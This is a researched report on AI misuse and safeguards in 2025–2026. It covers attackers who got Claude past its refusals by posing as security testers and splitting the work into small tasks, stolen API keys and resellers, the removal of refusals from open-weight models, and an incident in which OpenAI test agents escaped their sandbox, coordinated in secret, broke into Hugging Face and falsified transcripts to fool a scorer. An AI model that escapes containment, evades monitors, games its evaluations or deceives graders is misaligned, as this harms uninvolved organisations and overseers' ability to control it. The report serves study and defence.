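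Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers passed it off as defensive security testing and divided it into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. Monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, but only after the attackers had launched their campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

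Some security researchers doubted this account when it appeared because they could check little of it. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, that defenders use to look for the same intruders. It could see only what happened inside Claude. It also had a product to promote, since the same document recommends AI for cyber defence. These are good reasons to treat the 80–90% figure as a rough estimate, but not to dismiss the whole account.

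### What Anthropic found in 2026

The following year, Anthropic gave outsiders more evidence to check. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists technical traces for many of its cases, and outsiders have confirmed parts of it. Microsoft, for example, had already described some of the methods of a Russian espionage group that used Claude.

The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. They cover cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, in which a rival covertly collects a model's answers to train its own model. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse. Only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

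The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is rather generous to the company. In many of the cases, Claude had already done a good deal of work before Anthropic closed the accounts:

| Operation | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage, mainly against Ukraine and Europe | Targeted over 20 organisations and took email from at least eight |
| One French-speaking activist attacking European political groups and their suppliers | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
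| Consultant building a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Designed it to cover about 25 million SIM cards; the system runs without Claude |
| Chinese security bodies monitoring dissidents | Got Claude to name ten citizens for "control", after it had first refused a related request |
| Weapons developers in northern Yemen | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |

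The Malian system stayed in use after the ban, and the group in Yemen had built simulation tools that work offline.

Anthropic says that several of the cyber campaigns would previously have needed a team of skilled people. Its investigators are well placed to judge how much of the work Claude did, but they had no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. The cases are therefore clearer evidence of what people did with a model than of how much it helped them.

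According to Anthropic, OpenAI has warned about illicit distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own tracker of the problem in 2026. The companies exchange information because each sees only its own part of an operation. For example, one Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, while models from other providers edited pictures and suggested replies for its human workers. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya.

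### Five cases of biological research

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development. The evidence is ambiguous. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
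| Grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Classifier blocked the requests, which led to an investigation |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Did not block it; Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Design of molecules based on animal venoms | Mostly did not intervene |
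| Redesign of several toxins | Mostly did not intervene |

Claude's classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to in all five cases. They target help that would let novices make known biological weapons, and the last three projects largely didn't involve such help. All five projects had plausible medical or defensive uses. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge a skilled scientist's intentions from the text, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes.

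The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thinks the older models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design, so forcing the researcher to use them probably reduced the uplift.

Attackers can also get around a strong safeguard by using another company's model. The chikungunya request came through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to handle biology requests that Claude would refuse. In a separate case, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose those models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Both cases fit FAR.AI's argument in July that attackers would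 look for the least protected model.

### When every request looks harmless

A safeguard that checks one request at a time can miss an attack because no single request reveals the whole plan. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group developing spyware, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small pieces across several sessions. In other cases, any one exchange contained little to detect. A Russian buyer trying to get round European trade controls asked for price quotations, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all of which ordinary businesses need.

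Monitoring a whole account helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. One such request raises the odds of an attack to only about 2 in 100,000, which is far too low to justify blocking it. But if the account makes 20 such requests, and each is independent evidence, the odds become:

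2²⁰ ÷ 100,000 ≈ 10

The account is now about ten times as likely to belong to an attacker as not, although no single request was suspicious enough to block.

Legitimate security testers make many of the same requests as criminals, so 20 requests are weaker evidence than 20 independent clues. Investigators can also look beyond individual requests, at how fast they arrive and whether the account is connected to others they have banned. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic at times saw several operations a second, too fast for a person to have typed each instruction.

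Attackers can weaken this kind of monitoring by spreading requests across more accounts. If the 20 requests in the example came from ten accounts, two from each, the odds for each account would be 4 in 100,000. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic therefore tries to connect accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can close them together.

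Account monitoring also requires the developer to keep records. Some services offer "zero data retention", meaning they do not store what customers write. This protects confidential information, but it leaves investigators with nothing to review later. The platform behind the chikungunya request used such a service to hide its users' work. Anthropic now considers at least some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology. Companies with trade secrets or patient records may reasonably object, and a developer that insists on retention could lose them as customers.

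### Stolen and resold access

An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Anyone who steals the key can use the model for free and, more importantly for safeguards, benefit from the customer's good reputation. Even a developer that carefully checked the customer's identity may not know who is sending the requests.

The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems. Where the keys were stolen from matters for deciding who was at fault but makes little difference to whether the safeguards can identify an attacker.

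Resellers cause a different problem by putting many users behind one account. The poxvirus application came through an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator looking at that account would see a confusing mixture of projects. If the developer closes the account, the customers can buy access from another reseller.

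Resellers replace lost accounts quickly. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of being banned and was working from accounts under new identities within weeks. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba used for distillation, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Bans still inconvenience attackers, but deter them less than they would if each attacker had only one identity.

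Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. This makes creating accounts in bulk more expensive, but it does much less to stop a thief from using a verified customer's key.

The same weakness affects trusted-user programmes for vetted organisations. Suppose that such a programme has 200 members and that each has a 1% chance of losing a key to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

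1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Vetting can keep dishonest applicants out of a programme, but honest members may still fail to protect their access. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring members after admitting them, as Anthropic says it does with organisations exempt from some of its biological safeguards.

Criminals have tried to reach restricted models through other companies. A Russian-speaking group stole keys from a company that supplies AI services, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt to reach that model failed.

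### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, soon after Anthropic published these cases, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that people using AI agents had attacked organisations in several sectors. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

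The NCSC does not think AI has given typical attackers new abilities. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploit are familiar. Martin reports that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also currently easy to detect because the agents generate so much conspicuous network activity, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to detect.

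Anthropic likewise found that the cyberattacks in its report relied on familiar methods. But it also described a Chinese-speaking group whose agents produced more than a dozen possible discoveries of unknown software flaws in one month. This doesn't necessarily contradict the NCSC, which was describing attacks that organisations had reported, whereas Anthropic could also see what attackers were preparing. The NCSC's finding is therefore more reassuring about that autumn's attacks than about later ones.

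Attackers reportedly used one of the freely available tools to compromise the European Commission in October. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the same tool.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the rise, so its size is hard to judge. It reports that only three weeks before the NCSC's warning of 24 November, officials were pointing to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI agents, which would increase the number of attacks they attribute to AI even if the true number stayed the same.

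Developers could influence only some of these attacks. They can act against stolen keys and illegal resellers, but they can't ban someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Victims must rely mostly on their own defences against attacks that use open models this way.

### How much goes undetected?

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans show that its safeguards and investigators catch some misuse, but not what proportion. If the 832 were 90% of the offending accounts, Anthropic missed about 90 others, but if they were only 10%, it missed nearly 7,500. A rise in bans could likewise mean either more misuse or better detection.

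The people who get caught may also be more careless than those who don't. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. Someone who never mentions an employer, uses a stolen key and makes only ordinary requests is less likely to appear in a developer's report. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how skilled the average attacker is.

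Outsiders have alerted a developer to misuse that its own systems had not found. Of the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes, it discovered two after tips, one from OpenAI and one from investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group.

Tips of this kind could help estimate how many cases the developer missed if outsiders also recorded the operations it had already found. If independent investigators identified ten operations and the developer had caught eight of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 80%. Ten cases would give only a rough estimate, however, and the operations outsiders can find may also be easier for the developer to find. Anthropic's report contains no such comparison.

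The Nuclear Threat Initiative found it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attempts it described, and judged the risks manageable. It also warned against dismissing the findings or overreacting to them. The warning is sensible, but the detections justify only cautious optimism, because a company can only report the misuse it has found.

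## Models whose weights anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy. The developer can't see who is using that copy or for what, so it can't look for misuse. Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), released the weights of several very capable models in 2026. Some of the attackers the NCSC described that autumn were using cheap open models.

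### What remains after release

Most system-level safeguards depend on controlling access to the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that developers can't apply monitoring, classifiers or bans to every user once the weights are public. A company that hosts the model for others can still run its own checks, but users who dislike those checks can get the model elsewhere.

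Refusal training remains in the downloaded copy, but researchers regard it as well established that people with access to the weights can often undo it easily. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists many earlier attempts to make such training permanent, all of which modest retraining could reverse. Organisations can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it on their own harmless data. Davies said that AISI's team had seen much less progress in safeguarding models whose weights attackers can change than closed ones, although it has broken the safeguards on closed models too.

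| Safeguard | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Affects every user | Still affects every user, within limits |
| Refusal training | Attackers need a jailbreak | Users can often remove it |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Can cover all traffic | Work only where a host runs them |
| Account checks and bans | Developer decides who gets access | Don't apply to private copies |
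| Repairs | Can reach everyone at once | Reach only people who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Possible within hours, as with Fable 5 | Impossible |

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, the company's July model, with much more training.

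That training also made the model better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

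| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 points without filtering and still raised it by 48 with filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Filtering looks more effective when measured by failures, since the released model failed twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%. That would hinder an attacker who needed to exploit one particular flaw, but it would barely affect one who could choose among many targets.

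Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which developers rarely do. Z.ai published no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those closed models still have their system-level safeguards. Under Moonshot's principle, a company could publish the weights of a model of any strength, as long as someone else had a stronger one behind a classifier.

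### What outside testers found

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July and published the results four days before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models did so in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

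K3.1 Pro was much closer to the frontier. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. On these tests, Moonshot's filtering did not stop K3.1 Pro from matching Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

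K3.1 Pro's refusals could also be bypassed. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in FAR.AI's tests, the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a bypass. The bypass worked in every domain FAR.AI tested.

Quick government tests like the one in July are unusual. A former State Department official writing in Just Security calls American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. CAISI tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but officials hesitated and did not publish the results for months.

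### Less evidence on biology

Evaluators have published much less about what open models can do in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence of weaker refusals but not of greater danger.

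The gap between open models and the frontier in general scientific knowledge is small. On the science test GPQA, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On a test of developing software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. An open model may therefore be closer to the frontier in biology than in hacking. But good test scores don't establish uplift, and Reflection's small trial found no material help from Kimi K3. None of these results can be converted into an estimate of how many months open models lag behind the frontier on biological weapons.

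### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filtering the training data is the main remedy for open models because its effect remains in every copy. A user who wants the missing knowledge has to put it back, which is harder than removing the model's refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest openly documented experiments of their time on filtering training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some. The strictest version discarded every document that a keyword list flagged, about 8% of the main dataset. A milder version kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

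The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with no measurable loss on general subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can retrain a model at all can afford to continue for longer. They think good training material would be harder to get than more training steps. The relatively harmless research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

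The method has several other limits:

- **Knowledge supplied by the user.** When the researchers gave the filtered models a text containing the answer, the models used it. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no defence they tried withstood a combination of attacks. If users can find the text themselves, however, a model that repeats it adds little.
- **Size.** Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in these experiments. Nobody can assume that a model so much larger would be equally unable to fill the gaps.
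- **Loss of useful knowledge.** The filtered models did well in school and college biology, but the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of that comparison because they overlap with the removed material. The results therefore can't show how much a vaccine researcher would lose.

Filtering is less dependable for specialised biology models than the results for text models suggest. Princeton CITP's later paper, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, covers models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers had left out data on dangerous pathogens, but researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist inside a model and that common techniques could recover it. A model that has learned how viruses work in general may be able to infer something about viruses left out of its training data.

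Filtering looks even weaker in cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, which include some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon. Exploiting software depends much more on general programming skill. Moonshot kept its coding data, and the model retained most of its hacking ability. Removing more of that ability would probably require making the model worse at programming, which few customers would want. The experiment was an incomplete test, though, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and inherited whatever K3 had already learned.

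### A delay of about five months

The lag between closed and open models limits how long safeguards on closed models can keep a capability from attackers. Even if those safeguards were perfect, an attacker could wait until an open model was equally capable.

| Open model | What the testers measured | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
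| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability (CAISI) | Leading models | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that open models might not reproduce the large jump that closed models had made that spring. K3.1 Pro did reproduce it, and AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held. K3.1 Pro's weights were due by 4 November, less than five months after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June.

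A few months can still be valuable to defenders. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. If open models are ten months behind closed ones, about 3% of the flaws that a new closed model can find will remain when an open model catches up. With a lag of seven months, about 9% will remain, and with four months, 25%. In this example, cutting the lag from ten months to four leaves attackers eight times as many flaws. The calculation also assumes that defenders can use the closed model, but those whose requests its classifiers block cannot.

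These estimates are rough. AISI estimated the lag for simulated attacks using a small number of networks without human defenders, and it did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models. The lag also depends on the task. K3 completed the simulated corporate attack at least once, but it never gained full control of the target software in 41 exploit-development tasks, while the leading American models succeeded in 20 on average.

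Price is little obstacle to using open models. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices let attackers partly make up for open models' lower reliability by making more attempts, though repeated failures would attract attention on a well-monitored network.

### The case for open release

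Many people need open models for reasons unrelated to avoiding safeguards. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. The provider can't change or discontinue a downloaded copy, which helps scientists repeat experiments. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's teams, also requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published the models they had trained on filtered data so that others could study the effects of the filtering.

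Open models also help defenders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out the usual argument that broad access lets more researchers audit systems and find weaknesses together. Moonshot adds that more organisations can check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the July intrusion by OpenAI's models. Defenders who run their own models don't risk having a provider's classifier block their legitimate work.

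Open models also have the benefit of increasing competition. When Kimi K3 came out, Fortune (2026) noted that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning the cost of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A good open model gives them an alternative, so they depend less on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. The June order that cut off foreign users of Fable 5 could not have cut them off from an open model they had already downloaded.

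### A release that nobody can reverse

The same permanence is the main objection to open release, because a criminal who downloads a model can keep it just as a hospital can.

Developers of closed models can correct some mistakes after release, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done after reports of jailbreaks. FAR.AI published its bypass of K3.1 Pro on 9 November, five days after the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. Moonshot could still improve its own service, but it could not fix other people's copies. Tests before release therefore matter much more for an open model, and they have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

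Supporters of a release can argue that it adds little if similar models are already available. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's exploit test, so on that measure its publication gave attackers nothing new. But K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, which suggests that its release did add something. The argument is also less reassuring when every developer uses it, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can greatly increase the abilities available without safeguards over a year.

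The benefits of openness are a good reason to publish the weights of models with modest hacking and biological abilities. The case is much weaker for a model like K3.1 Pro, whose closed equivalent Anthropic had considered too dangerous to offer the public without strict safeguards. Even a delay of a few months would have given defenders time to use the closed models first.

Distributors and governments also make these choices. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper, who also co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, wrote it with three colleagues. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Distributors matter because a website that offers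 the weights, or a cloud company that runs the model, can still refuse a customer after the developer has lost control. They can slow the spread of a dangerous model, but they can't recover copies that people have already made.

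## OpenAI's test agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. They were trying to score well on the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, people had chosen the targets.

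The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### The test and the missed warnings

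The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some had large enough budgets to work for days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

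The trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training its research models:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
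| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and announces it publicly |

### Isolation from the internet

OpenAI meant the agents to work without direct access to the internet. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could reach the internet. By 26 May, agents in training had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

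OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, after agents had taken it over, but within two days agents were using it to reach the internet again. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI discovered the July escape only when it investigated the alert of 19 July.

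### Separation between agents

Each agent was meant to work alone. But Artifactory did not keep its users' activity separate, and on 12 May an agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, using the service as an improvised message board.

OpenAI's staff found the message board in late May and again on 27 June. The rebuild of Artifactory erased it only as a side effect, and agents set up new boards on 8 July. METR found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on the main new board within three hours of its first message. They later created personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments.

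The board made the attack much larger than any one agent could have managed. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and posted them on the board for the others. The next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. Once agents could run commands on a single server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

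### A shared credential

Many research jobs shared an Artifactory credential that OpenAI had provided so that agents could install packages. The agents also used it to write their messages, which required no hacking. On 26 June, they combined the credential with a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory.

OpenAI found this out on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory the night before. The company revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. But the agents found they could leave messages without a credential, and on 13 July they regained administrator access by another route. When responders cleaned up the service on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

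Isolation, separation and access control all depended on Artifactory, so they were not independent layers. OpenAI now says that each security objective needs several independent controls.

### Alerts

OpenAI's security monitoring was meant to detect suspicious behaviour on its networks and accounts. It produced useful alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but OpenAI's timeline lists none for the three days when its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate.

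OpenAI also had more revealing monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. These monitors did not cover the tests in this incident, although the agents' reasoning contained plenty to flag. One agent wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using AI to pick out related signals from its security data. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. By contrast, OpenAI had switched off the equivalent safeguards for the agents carrying out the attack. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders.

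### Human response

People at OpenAI had three chances to act before the intrusion. The team that saw the message board in late May did not prompt a wider response. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found its agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The best opportunity came on 5 July, when OpenAI had evidence that agents had taken over Artifactory. Responders repaired the known weaknesses, and cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. At least two groups of employees had already seen the board.

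Even on 19 July the response was slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have" instead. The summary's wording is more accurate, since by 5 July the company knew that agents had broken into its own infrastructure.

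### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They read or analysed a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

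About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% participated. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

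METR also corrected OpenAI's (2026) first public account, which said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw. Most joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although about 30% of the agents in one sample were primarily looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts.

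The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Some agents also learned to falsify their transcripts to deceive the scorer they expected, making it look as if a command had produced a result it had not. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive people.

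OpenAI's account seems to conflict with this finding. The company says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use other records, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because investigators and monitors can't reconstruct what an agent did from false records. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, which was often very candid.

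OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the planned repairs. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why its controls failed.

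OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that every important omission is noted in it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was analysing. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

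Access to transcripts made a large difference to the findings. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set covered over 90%. The investigators discovered the successful falsifications only on the third visit, and would have missed them if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

### Why the agents did it

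OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident. The most basic is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its developer did not intend. Models learn partly by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the high reward it received taught the model that breaking in worked.

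OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the internal model. This suggests, but does not prove, that the cheating caused the July attack, and OpenAI says only that it may have contributed. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same test.

Persistence made the problem worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The difference between the two groups is larger than those percentages suggest:

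(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

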